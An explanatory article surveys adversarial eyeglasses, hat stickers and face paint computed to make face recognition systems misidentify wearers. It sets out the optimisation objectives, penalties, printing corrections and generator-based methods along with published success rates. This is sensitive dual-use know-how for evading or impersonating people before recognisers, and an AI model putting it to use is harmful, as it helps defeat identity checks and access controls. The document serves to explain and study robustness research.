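# Adversarial eyeglasses and other accessories made by generative networks against face recognition

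## Face recognition, adversarial accessories and generative networks

An adversarial accessory is a wearable object, most often a pair of eyeglass frames, with a printed pattern computed to make a face recognition system misidentify the wearer. The eyeglass version dates from 2016, when Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues reported in *Accessorize to a Crime* that neural networks had classified three of them as other people when they wore printed frames in front of a camera. Hats, stickers, face masks and medical bandages have followed, according to *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide identity in images. Several of the later methods, unlike the original, produce the pattern with a generative network, which is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. These methods differ in how they use the network.

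### How a recogniser reaches a decision

In face recognition, a detector first finds the face in the picture. An alignment step then shifts, turns and scales the face into a standard pose within an image of fixed size, 224 by 224 pixels in the 2016 experiments. The recogniser, a neural network, converts the aligned image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the face. The length of the vector depends on the network's design. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) used two networks, VGG, whose vectors contain 4,096 numbers, and OpenFace, whose vectors contain 128.

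The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) describes the simplest training scheme, in which the developer feeds the network pairs of photographs. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to raise a pair's similarity score if both photographs show the same person and to lower it if they show two people. After enough pairs, photographs of the same person yield vectors that lie close together despite changes in light and angle, even for people whose pictures were not in the training set.

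In some systems, a final layer then uses the vector to assign a probability to each person on a fixed list of enrolled people, and the system picks the most probable person. Most of the recognisers in the 2016 and 2019 eyeglass experiments worked this way, with 10 or 143 people on the list. Such a system always picks somebody unless the operator sets a minimum probability for a match.

Other systems compare faces directly. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, write the comparison as a squared distance between two feature vectors, each scaled to length one:

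$$\mathcal{D}(x_s, x_t) = \lVert f(x_s) - f(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x_s$ and $x_t$ are the two images and $f$ is the recogniser. For vectors of length one, this distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so a small distance means a high cosine similarity. In verification, the task at a passport gate, the system checks whether the similarity of two images exceeds a threshold. In identification, it compares one new image with a gallery and returns the closest identity, several candidates, or no match.

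The threshold the operator sets determines which errors the system makes. A strict threshold yields few false accepts, in which the system declares two different people to be the same, but more false rejects, in which it fails to match two images of one person. A lenient threshold does the reverse. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best algorithm as of 30 March 2026 missed one true match in 500 on police mugshots with the threshold set for one false match in a million. When the gallery held visa photographs and the new image came from a kiosk camera, the miss rate rose to about one in 30. The small recognisers in the eyeglass research face the same trade-off, with less accurate results. Sharif and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.92 for their ten-person VGG network accepted every correct identity and no wrong one. For the OpenFace network with 143 people, a threshold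 of 0.91 accepted the correct identity only 59% of the time and a wrong one in 2% of cases.

Operators do not always agree on the right threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union once ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition at its default threshold of 80%, and it matched 28 members to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. NIST, the US standards agency that tests commercial algorithms, considers a threshold appropriate for automated uses such as aircraft boarding and access control, where false positives must be rare and a human seldom steps in.

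### Dodging, impersonation and what the attacker knows

The wearer of an adversarial accessory wants the system to make one of two errors. In dodging, the system recognises the wearer as anyone other than themselves, while in impersonation it recognises them as a specific person chosen beforehand. For a verification system, dodging is a false reject when the wearer is compared with their own photograph, and impersonation is a false accept when they are compared with the target's. An impersonator may want to unlock somebody else's phone, while a dodger may simply object to a shop's cameras.

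Impersonation is usually harder than dodging. If a system recognises 143 people, a dodger can be mistaken for any of the 142 others, while an impersonator must be mistaken for one particular person. When Sharif and colleagues drew coloured frames onto photographs in 2016, dodging succeeded every time on all three of their recognisers. Impersonation succeeded every time on two of them, but in only 91.67% of attempts on the third, which had 2,622 identities to choose from. They conjectured that other identities lie between some wearers and their targets, so the altered image has to cross several boundaries to reach the target. The gap was wider with printed frames. Dodging worked in 80% to 100% of images, though the 80% result needed enlarged frames after the standard size had failed completely. Impersonation worked in 16.13% to 100% of images, depending on the wearer and the target.

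Impersonation is even harder when the system accepts a match only above a minimum probability. One of the 2016 authors passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of images when the system simply chose the most probable identity, and in 48.48% when it also applied a threshold. A threshold doesn't make dodging harder, because the attacker succeeds whether the system returns the wrong name or no match.

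The rule has exceptions in systems that compare pairs of faces. Xiao and colleagues computed eyeglass frames on a recogniser called CosFace, drew them digitally onto celebrity portraits and tested the images on two other recognisers. On ArcFace, impersonation succeeded for 65.75% of pairs and dodging for 53.75%. On FaceNet, dodging was more successful, at 95.5% compared with 52.5% for impersonation. A plausible reason is that both attacks on verification must push a single similarity score across the same threshold, so a lenient threshold makes impersonation easier and a strict one makes dodging easier.

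Dodging rates also need a baseline, because a recogniser sometimes fails on a person wearing ordinary glasses. An evaluator who ignores this will credit the adversarial pattern with failures that any frames would have caused. Sharif and colleagues reported in 2019 that frames with no adversarial content made their 143-person VGG network misidentify people 26.87% of the time, until they retrained it on faces with glasses added.

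Success depends just as much on the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the recogniser's architecture and weights, and can calculate how a change to any pixel will alter the output. In a black-box setting, the attacker knows neither, and must either send the system many images and observe its answers or compute the pattern on a substitute recogniser and hope it also works on the real one. When it does, this is called transfer. Xiao and colleagues argue that transfer is the realistic case, because deployed systems rarely give outsiders their weights or unlimited queries. Sharif and colleagues assume white-box access for most of their work, as is standard in studies of robustness. Developers can learn from a white-box result how a network behaves in the worst case, but the result alone is weak evidence that an attack would work on a phone or an airport gate.

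### From adversarial examples to eyeglass frames

Accessories belong to a larger family of inputs called adversarial examples: images, sounds or other data that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network misclassifies them. Christian Szegedy and co-workers gave an early recipe for images, which Sharif and colleagues restate as a minimisation:

$$\min_{r} \; \bigl|f(x+r) - h_t\bigr| + \kappa\,|r|$$

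In this formula, $x$ is the original image, $r$ is the change to it, and $f(x+r)$ is the network's list of probabilities for the altered image. The list $h_t$ has a 1 for the target identity and a 0 for everyone else. The first term shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the target, the second shrinks as the change gets fainter, and the constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. Because the network is differentiable, a computer can calculate which way to adjust each pixel, and it repeats small adjustments until the classification changes.

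Researchers have offered more than one explanation for why faint changes can fool a network. Szegedy's group at first suspected blind spots, regions of the space of possible images that training data almost never reach. A later explanation, which the 2016 paper also reports, is that many tiny changes add up. Each unit in a network responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels supplies 150,528 inputs. If each one changes slightly in the direction that increases the sum, the total shift is large.

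When Sharif and colleagues let a program alter any pixel of the face in a digital image, all 20 simulated attackers achieved both dodging and impersonation. The average change was 1.7 intensity levels per pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.93, on a scale where each colour channel has 256 levels. Nobody could wear such a change, though. When the same researchers printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the process introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, with a standard deviation of 38.22. That average error was more than thirteen times the average change in the attack. Even if somebody could paint the required pattern onto their skin, it would probably be lost before the image reached the recogniser.

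An attack that uses a wearable object leaves most of the face unchanged but can make strong changes where the object sits. The frames in the 2016 study covered about 6.5% of the aligned image, or some 3,260 of its 50,176 pixels, but the pattern within that area could take any printable colour, so an error of 20 or 30 levels would no longer necessarily make the attack fail. Alignment also helps because it puts the frames in nearly the same place in every image. Glasses attract less attention from bystanders than heavy camouflage make-up does, and someone wearing loud spectacles can plausibly attribute a recognition failure to chance.

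Even with strong colours, the pattern has to keep working as the wearer turns, moves away from the camera or walks into different light, and it cannot be recomputed once printed. Wei and colleagues add that the camera also alters the pattern before it reaches the recogniser, through lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and file compression.

### Generative adversarial networks

This sort of minimisation requires a formula for everything the designer wants, and there is none for looking like an ordinary pair of glasses, though there is one for misclassification. Sharif and colleagues describe several failed attempts to write one, including an algorithm that favoured symmetric and repeating patterns, which real frames often lack. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, can avoid the problem by learning from examples what ordinary glasses look like.

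*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which trains two neural networks together. The generator turns a latent vector, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator scores an image between 0 and 1, estimating the probability that it came from a collection of real images. The paper compares the pair to counterfeiters and police, each improving in response to the other. Training alternates between the two networks. One step adjusts the discriminator on a batch of real and generated images, so that it scores the real ones higher and the generated ones lower. The next adjusts the generator's parameters so that its images score higher. The generator never receives a real image, so it learns about real glasses only from the discriminator's scores and from which changes to its own images would raise them.

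Both networks have a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. With $G$ for the generator, $D$ for the discriminator, $z$ for a latent vector, $x$ for a real image and $\lg$ for the logarithm to base 2, the standard losses are

$$\text{Loss}_G = \sum_{z} \lg\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)$$

$$\text{Loss}_D = -\sum_{x} \lg D(x) \;-\; \sum_{z} \lg\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)$$

If the discriminator scores a generated pair of glasses at 0.2 and a real pair at 0.9, the generator's loss is $\lg 0.8$, or about −0.32, and the discriminator's is about 0.47. If the generator improves so that its glasses score 0.5, while the real pair stays at 0.9, the generator's loss falls to $\lg 0.5$, which is −1, and the discriminator's rises to about 1.15. The two changes are equal in size because both losses contain the same term for generated images, with opposite signs.

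Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best possible discriminator gives each image a score equal to its probability among real images divided by the sum of its probabilities among real and generated ones. A score of 0.2 then means that a design is four times as common in the generator's output as in the real collection, and a score of 0.5 means that it is equally common in both. If the generator reproduces the real collection perfectly, every image scores 0.5 and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

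That end state is an ideal, because the proof assumes that the two players can choose any function, whereas actual networks can only adjust their parameters. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual conditions for convergence do not hold in that case. In one known failure, the generator maps many different latent vectors to the same image, so its output loses variety. In another, the images generated early in training are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the generator's loss goes flat. To address this second failure, Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) recommends that the generator instead minimise $-\lg D(G(z))$. When the discriminator gives an image a score of 0.01, this loss provides a training signal 99 times as strong, measured at the raw value that the discriminator converts into a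 probability.

The word "adversarial" has two meanings here, which Goodfellow and colleagues warned against confusing in 2014. In a GAN, it refers to the contest between two networks during training, while an adversarial example is an input that deceives a trained network. A discriminator is also a neural network, so it can be deceived this way too. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that adversarial examples can make a network confident about a class without displaying any feature a person would associate with it. A high score from a discriminator therefore does not guarantee that a pair of glasses will convince people, which only people can judge.

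### Infrared eyewear is something else

Most glasses that shops advertise against facial recognition in 2026 interfere with near-infrared light instead of carrying a pattern computed against a recogniser. Many cameras, including those that unlock phones, illuminate the face with this light and record the reflection. Zenni, an online retailer, sells a lens coating called ID Guard that it says reflects up to 80% of near-infrared wavelengths. Reflectacles, a brand covered in BGR's *Steer Clear Of Public Facial Recognition With This Simple Glasses Upgrade*, uses lenses that absorb near-infrared light.

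Reporters who tried the coating for 404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses Are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* (2025) could not unlock an iPhone while wearing it, and infrared photographs showed their eyes blacked out. The coating offered no protection against photographs taken with an ordinary camera in daylight. In contrast, most of the published work on computed patterns targets colour images in visible light and does not interfere with the camera's illumination.

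Adversarial accessories are not limited to visible light. Cohen and Sharif, of Tel Aviv University, computed a wearable one against recognisers that take near-infrared images. But a bold pattern alone does not make an accessory adversarial. PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* (2026) describes black-and-white 3D-printed sunglasses that their designer based on the "dazzle" camouflage of early twentieth-century warships. The article mentions no computation against any recogniser, and without such computation there is no particular reason to expect the pattern to move a feature vector in a useful direction.

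### Three ways to find the pattern

Direct optimisation, the 2016 method, adjusts the colours of the frame pixel by pixel and adds one formula for smoothness and another for printability. In 2019, Sharif and colleagues proposed adversarial generative nets (AGNs), which train a generator against a discriminator and a fixed recogniser at once, reasoning that examples of real glasses define realism better than any formula. Xiao and colleagues used latent search, which leaves a generator trained on human faces unchanged and varies only its latent vector, expecting face-like patterns to transfer better to recognisers the attacker cannot inspect. The methods differ in how well the pattern works when printed and worn, whether people take it for an ordinary accessory, how well it transfers to wearers and recognisers not used to compute it, and whether it still works against a recogniser built to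 resist it.

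## The case for optimising the pattern directly

The 2016 frames covered about 3,260 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, so direct optimisation adjusts nearly 10,000 numbers. The researcher writes each requirement as a formula, adds the formulas together and has the computer lower the total. Anyone can read those requirements, remove one and measure the effect. The method needs a digital model of the frame, photographs of the wearer and access to the recogniser, but no collection of real glasses to learn from.

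There is also a mathematical argument for optimising the pattern directly. Any image a generator can produce is also a possible setting of the pixels, so the best possible pixel pattern must score at least as well on the same objective as the best one a generator can produce. In practice, direct optimisation may never find that pattern, because it uses gradient descent, which is guaranteed to reach the best solution only for convex objectives, and a neural network's objective is not convex. A better score on the recogniser used for the optimisation also does not guarantee a better result on a different one.

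### From photographs to a pattern

Sharif and colleagues measure how far the recogniser is from a given answer with softmax loss, a standard quantity in training classifiers:

$$\text{softmaxloss}(f(x), c) = -\log\left(\frac{e^{\langle h_c, f(x)\rangle}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\langle h_i, f(x)\rangle}}\right)$$

In this formula $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the recogniser's output, with one entry for each of the $N$ people on its list, and $c$ is the person in question. The vector $h_c$ has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere, so the inner product $\langle h_c, f(x)\rangle$ picks out entry $c$. In the usual form of this loss, the entries are raw scores and the result is the negative logarithm of the probability the recogniser gives to person $c$. A probability of 0.85 then gives a loss of 0.16, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The 2016 paper instead describes the entries as probabilities.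 The loss can then vary by no more than 1, but it is still lowest when the recogniser gives person $c$ a probability of 1.

An impersonator wants a low loss for the target $c_t$, and a dodger wants a high loss for their own identity $c_x$. With $r$ for the change to the frame's pixels, the two goals are

$$\min_r \; \text{softmaxloss}(f(x+r), c_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_r \; -\text{softmaxloss}(f(x+r), c_x)$$

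The program starts with frames in a solid colour, such as yellow, and draws them onto a photograph of the wearer. It calculates the gradient $g$, which gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, and replaces $r$ by $r - \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size. It repeats this up to 300 times.

A pattern computed from one photograph may fail on the next, because the wearer's pose and expression change. Sharif and colleagues therefore add up the loss over a set of photographs and look for one pattern that works on all of them. Glasses also slip, so at each step the program moves the frames by up to three pixels horizontally or vertically and rotates them by up to four degrees. With about 30 photographs, one step took 52.72 seconds on a laptop of the time, and a full run took about 4.4 hours.

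*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists random transformations of this kind, total variation and the non-printability score as three widely used techniques for making physical attacks robust. The 2016 paper applied the last two as penalties on the pattern itself.

### Total variation

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

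$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{v_{i,j}^2 + w_{i,j}^2}$$

For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of the pattern $r$, $v_{i,j}$ is the difference in value from the pixel below it, and $w_{i,j}$ is the difference from the pixel to its right. Sharif and colleagues kept the sum low because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, and because natural images consist largely of patches in which colour changes gradually.

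A two-by-two patch of grey pixels might have values of 0.2 in the left column and 0.6 in the right, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Each row contains one step of 0.4 and the columns contain none, so the total variation is 0.8. Swapping the two pixels in the bottom row produces a checkerboard. The top left pixel then differs by 0.4 from both the pixel beside it and the one below, so it contributes $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2}$, or about 0.57. The top right and bottom left pixels contribute 0.4 each. The total rises to 1.37, although the patch contains the same four values.

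The total variation penalty still allows sharp edges. A row of pixels with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6, the same as a row that climbs evenly through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The penalty mostly discourages colours that keep changing back and forth, as in fine speckle.

### The non-printability score

Printers cannot reproduce every colour that an image file can specify. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette that covered a fifth of the colour space, photographed it and obtained at least 10,000 distinct printable colours, which they reduced to 30 to save computing time. The non-printability score of a pixel is the product of its distances to those 30 colours:

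$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

The pixel's colour is $\hat{p}$, and $P$ is the set of printable colours, each a point with three coordinates between 0 and 1. A pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. If a pixel exactly matches a printable colour, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero.

The product works badly for pixels that match none of the 30 printable colours. A colour at a distance of 0.5 from all 30 is far from anything printable, yet its score is $0.5^{30}$, about one billionth. If every pixel in the frame had this colour, the scores would add up to about 0.000003, and the paper's weight of 0.25 for this term would reduce the sum to less than a millionth. A single step of 0.01 between two neighbouring pixels adds about two thousand times as much through the total variation term. The score can still push the pattern away from extreme colours,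 because it grows quickly once the distances exceed 1 (thirty distances of 1.1 give about 17), but it hardly distinguishes between the other colours.

Later work often uses a different formula under the same name. The 2022 survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* takes the squared distance to the nearest printable colour, which gives the pixel in the example a score of 0.25. The survey attributes this version to the 2016 paper, but that paper gives the product.

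Sharif and colleagues also corrected for the printer outside the optimisation. They recorded which colour the printer produced for each colour they requested, and before printing a pattern they replaced each of its colours with the request that would produce the closest match. This step may have improved colour accuracy more than the score did.

### The full objective

For impersonation, the pieces combine into

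$$\min_r \left( \sum_{x \in X} \text{softmaxloss}(f(x+r), c_t) \; + \; \kappa_1 \, TV(r) \; + \; \kappa_2 \, NPS(r) \right)$$

where $X$ is the set of photographs of the wearer, $f$ the recogniser, $r$ the pattern and $c_t$ the target. The constants $\kappa_1 = 0.15$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.25$ set the weight of the two penalties. For dodging, the wearer's own identity $c_x$ replaces $c_t$ and the loss takes a minus sign. The authors found these weights effective, but the computing time kept them from trying many others.

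The same approach can serve other goals if the researcher replaces the first term. In the 2016 paper, Sharif and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation of the Viola–Jones face detector, to stop the system from finding a face. Changing only the pixels of the face hid 19 of 20 faces, with an average change of 16.06 intensity levels per pixel. When the researchers first added items such as a wig, a winter hat and glasses, they hid all 20 with an average change of 3.01. They did not physically test this attack or a version that needed no gradients and worked by querying Face++, a commercial recognition service.

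### Three people wearing the frames

The digital tests of the eyeglass attack had success rates of 91.67% to 100%, using 10 or 20 simulated attackers for each recogniser and three photographs of each attacker. Three of the authors took part in the printed test. To build recognisers that could identify them, the team kept the first 37 layers of a published 39-layer network and trained new final layers, once for ten people and once for 143, with about 40 photographs per person. The two recognisers correctly identified 97.43% and 96.75% of photographs held back from training.

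Each wearer then had five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs. The first session, without printed frames, supplied the set $X$, and each of the other four tested one attack. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and changed their pose slightly. A printed frame cost about 22 cents.

The table shows the share of images in which each attack succeeded. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the target's probability also passed 0.85 for the ten-person recogniser or 0.90 for the other.

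| Recogniser | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
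| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C could not dodge the ten-person recogniser in frames of the standard size. The researchers suspect that the recogniser had learned to associate glasses with C, the only person in its training set who wore them. They enlarged the frames from about 6% of the image to 10%, which made the attack work but also made the frames easier to notice.

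The success of impersonation depended on who was impersonating whom. Colin Powell and Clive Owen were difficult targets, and the recogniser accepted their impersonators in only about one image in six. Sharif and colleagues note that this rate may be enough against an access-control system that allows unlimited attempts. With the threshold in place, however, neither pattern succeeded, so further attempts would probably not have helped much. At its threshold, the 143-person recogniser still accepted 92.01% of correct identities.

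These percentages are shares of images, and all the images for any one attack show one person in one session. The evidence therefore consists of six dodging attempts, all of which worked once C had larger frames, and six impersonation attempts, four of which worked in most images. The paper acknowledges that a street camera would face a wider range of light and distance.

### Stronger recognisers and better penalties

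Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, used direct optimisation against ArcFace, a recogniser that compares feature vectors and was among the best publicly available at the time. Their accessory is a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a hat, which the wearer pulls down to the eyes. Its objective has only two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \cos(e_x, e_a) + \lambda \, TV$$

The feature vector $e_x$ comes from the image with the sticker and $e_a$ from an ordinary photograph of the same person, so a low cosine between them means the recogniser no longer matches the two images. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.0001. Komkov and Petiushko left out the non-printability score because it had no influence in their experiments, and worked on the geometry instead. To imitate paper on a hat, their program bent the flat sticker into a parabolic curve, tilted it and projected it onto the photograph at each step,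 with small random variations.

Ten people aged 5 to 36 wore the printed stickers. Similarity to their own photograph usually fell by more than 0.5, and for nine of the ten it ended at 0.2 or below. ArcFace's threshold on one benchmark ranged from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false accepts the operator tolerated, so these nine would have failed to match even at the most lenient setting. The two smallest drops were for children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with. Four people then tried their stickers in eleven other combinations of pose and light. The attack was weaker but still worked, and it worked best when the wearer leaned forward and showed more of the sticker. Many of the stickers looked like raised eyebrows, although the objective has no term for eyebrows.

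Total variation has had its critics too. Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022), in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, object that the 2016 penalty applies to every pixel from the first step, before the program has found anything that fools the recogniser. Their attack, known as Physical AX, delays the penalty:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(p_{i+1,j} - p_{i,j})^2 M_{i+1,j} M_{i,j} + (p_{i,j+1} - p_{i,j})^2 M_{i,j+1} M_{i,j}}$$

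Each $p_{i,j}$ is the distance a pixel has moved from its starting value, and $M_{i,j}$ is 1 if that distance has reached a threshold and 0 otherwise. The penalty counts a difference between two neighbouring pixels only when $M$ is 1 for both, so there is no penalty at the start, and a smooth patch of a new colour can form inside the pattern without a penalty for its outline. However, with a starting value of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.1, the rough checkerboard from the earlier example would also go unpenalised, because one pixel in every neighbouring pair has not moved. The patterns still came out smooth, with an average total variation of 20.93, compared with 19.39 under the 2016 penalty and 39.31 with no penalty.

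Singh and colleagues report that, in print, their penalty raised the average impersonation rate by a factor of 1.17 in white-box tests and 1.97 in black-box tests. Of the patterns that had already worked digitally, 30% still worked after printing with no penalty, 36% with the 2016 penalty and 39% with theirs. These figures are averages over four variants of the attack, and the 2016 penalty did better than theirs in one of them. Smoothness evidently helps a pattern keep working after it is printed and captured by a camera. However, the researchers tested printed photographs of faces with the frames already drawn on, as a person might submit for an identity document, and moved a camera around the flat paper, so nobody wore the glasses. A stronger version of their attack also adds faint noise to the rest of the face, which no accessory could carry.

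It is less clear whether smoothness matters when the pattern is not printed. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) optimised a dodging patch that the user displays on a phone held near the mouth. They expected the total variation penalty to matter less on a screen, so they made one version without it. Against a commercial face recognition camera, the version with the penalty succeeded in 56% of trials and the version without it in 48%. With five volunteers and 125 trials per version, the difference is ten trials and could be due to chance.

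Other recent refinements come from outside face recognition. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) grouped similar neighbouring pixels at every step and gave each group a single colour. These flat areas blur less than fine detail at a distance. On screens held against cardboard cut-outs, at 2 to 9 metres, their patches hid people from a person detector better than an earlier patch at most distances. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) replaced the product of distances with a smooth approximation of the distance to the nearest printable colour. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and found the printed colours 46% less vivid on average than the requested ones. Sharif and colleagues had also printed and photographed their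 2016 palette, though Shrestha and colleagues describe it as a fixed reference set.

Because the requirements are explicit, a researcher can also measure how much each one weakens the attack. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, optimised face paint made of stripes or chevrons, varying only their width, angle and colours. Each stripe had to be at least a sixteenth of the image wide so that a person could paint it. In digital tests, chevrons optimised against TransFace, a recent recogniser, reduced its accuracy to 46.6% when the program could choose any colour. When the colours had to stay close to a reference list, accuracy was 95.7%, and the attack had almost no effect. For one version of FaceNet, an older network, the same restriction made little difference, with accuracies of 0.6% and 3.7%. The team then took 1,120 photographs of 20 people and found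 that simulation had overestimated the paint's effect.

### Smooth, printable colours need not look like glasses

Neither of the two 2016 penalties is specific to eyewear. Plain frames in one printable colour score zero on both. Frames with soft blotches of pink, green and orange can score nearly as well, although they look unlike most glasses sold in shops. Tortoiseshell and striped frames have a high total variation, so the smoothness penalty also steers the search away from some patterns that people wear.

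Sharif and colleagues called inconspicuousness subjective and said that only studies with human subjects could measure it adequately. They left those studies to future work and took them up in 2019, when they used this attack as a baseline for their generator. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) calls conspicuous patterns inevitable in printed attacks, because the search over colours is unconstrained. Wei and colleagues argue that measures based on area or total variation understate the social consequences of wearing such an object in public.

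"Inevitable" is too strong, since a researcher can write more constraints. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, required their forehead patch to be symmetrical and grey, for instance. Shrestha and colleagues came closer to specifying an appearance by giving the program a reference design to follow. One term penalises any colour that strays too far from the design, and leaves smaller departures free. Another is a total variation penalty that weakens wherever the design has an edge of its own:

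$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flat}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert \nabla \delta(u) \rVert \; e^{-\lVert \nabla a(u) \rVert / \kappa} \right]$$

The pattern is $\delta$, the reference design is $a$, and $\nabla$ measures how sharply each changes at the point $u$. The constant $\kappa$ is 0.10, so where the design has an edge of strength 0.3, the penalty drops to 5% of its normal value. If the reference were a picture of tortoiseshell frames, this penalty would preserve the markings that ordinary total variation would smooth away.

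Shrestha and colleagues tested the idea on decals for vehicle roofs seen from the air. In simulation, decals computed with measured printer colours raised the failure rate of one network they were optimised against by about 12 percentage points. None of the printed decals succeeded when the team photographed them on die-cast vehicles, though the test was too small to rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%. The approach also requires someone to choose a design in advance and decide how far the pattern may depart from it.

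## The case for training a generator against the recogniser

A reference design describes only one pair of glasses. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues had earlier tried a broader approach in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018). They had no formula for what makes glasses look ordinary, so they used thousands of real designs instead. In 2019 they presented the method as a general framework.

The group had first tried to write the formula themselves. Sharif's doctoral thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them* (2019), recounts the attempts. In one, the program started with frames in a solid colour and gradually adjusted them until the recogniser erred, keeping one or more colour channels fixed. The group tried this with red, green and blue channels, and again with hue, saturation and brightness. With the hue fixed, for example, blue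 frames could become paler or darker but would stay blue. Another attempt used an evolutionary algorithm that favoured symmetrical and repeating patterns, with a type of network that computes the colour of each point from its position. Some attempts had limited success at making the frames look ordinary and at fooling the recogniser, and others failed completely.

Each attempt rested on a guess about what makes glasses look ordinary. A wrong guess rules out patterns that might have fooled the recogniser and doesn't make the glasses any more convincing. In his lecture slides *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their co-author Lujo Bauer presents the 2016 attack as a first attempt and the generator as a second, meant to capture hard-to-formalise constraints by encoding them in a neural network.

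In principle, the same procedure works for any requirement that a set of examples can illustrate. Sharif and colleagues suggest pictures of street signs as another training set. But unlike a smoothness penalty, a discriminator's standard is spread over hundreds of thousands of weights, so it is hard to find out which features of real glasses it has learned.

### Three networks, two of them in training

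Training an AGN involves three neural networks. The generator draws the glasses, the discriminator scores them against real ones, and the recogniser classifies a photograph with the glasses drawn on. Only the generator and the discriminator learn during this process. Sharif and colleagues train the recogniser beforehand and keep its weights fixed, because the glasses must later work against that same network.

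The recogniser still affects the result, because improving the glasses depends on how each of their pixels influences the recogniser's output. The program calculates this influence by backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, which works backwards from the output layer by layer. The calculation passes through the recogniser without changing it and continues into the generator, where the program adjusts the weights.

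The generator therefore trains against a discriminator that keeps changing and a recogniser that stays fixed. If the generator finds a trick that raises its realism score, the discriminator can learn to penalise it in the next round of training. But a weakness in the recogniser remains throughout training. If the recogniser were also trained on the generated glasses, the procedure would become adversarial training, which is a defence.

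Before any AGN training began, the researchers trained their recognisers on generated glasses. Ordinary frames had often been enough to make the recognisers fail, so the researchers added copies of the training photographs with frames from a non-adversarial generator. Two copies of each photograph were enough for the VGG networks. The smaller OpenFace networks needed ten copies for the ten-person version and a hundred for the 143-person version.

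### Earlier generators changed the whole image

Other researchers had already trained networks to produce adversarial examples. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained one that takes an image and returns an altered copy, by minimising

$$\beta \, L_X\bigl(g(x), x\bigr) + L_Y\bigl(f(g(x)), f(x)\bigr)$$

over a set of images. Here $x$ is the original, $g(x)$ the altered copy and $f$ the classifier, whose weights stay frozen. $L_X$ measures how far the copy is from the original. $L_Y$ measures how far the classifier's output is from a desired one, in which the target class comes first and the other classes keep their order. The weight $\beta$ balances the two. When Baluja and Fischer reduced it from 0.010 to 0.001, the success rate of their simplest network on handwritten digits rose from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the digits looked less like the originals. They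 note that $L_X$ would ideally match human perception, and that they used ordinary Euclidean distance for simplicity. They were missing the same formula as Sharif's group.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator. (This is a different Xiao from the one who proposed latent search.) Their method, AdvGAN, trains a generator that takes an image and outputs a small change to add to it. Its loss has three parts:

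$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

The first term falls as the target network becomes more likely to choose the wrong class. The second is the usual GAN loss, with a discriminator that learns to distinguish altered images from unaltered ones. The third is zero until the change to the image exceeds a set size. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the three terms.

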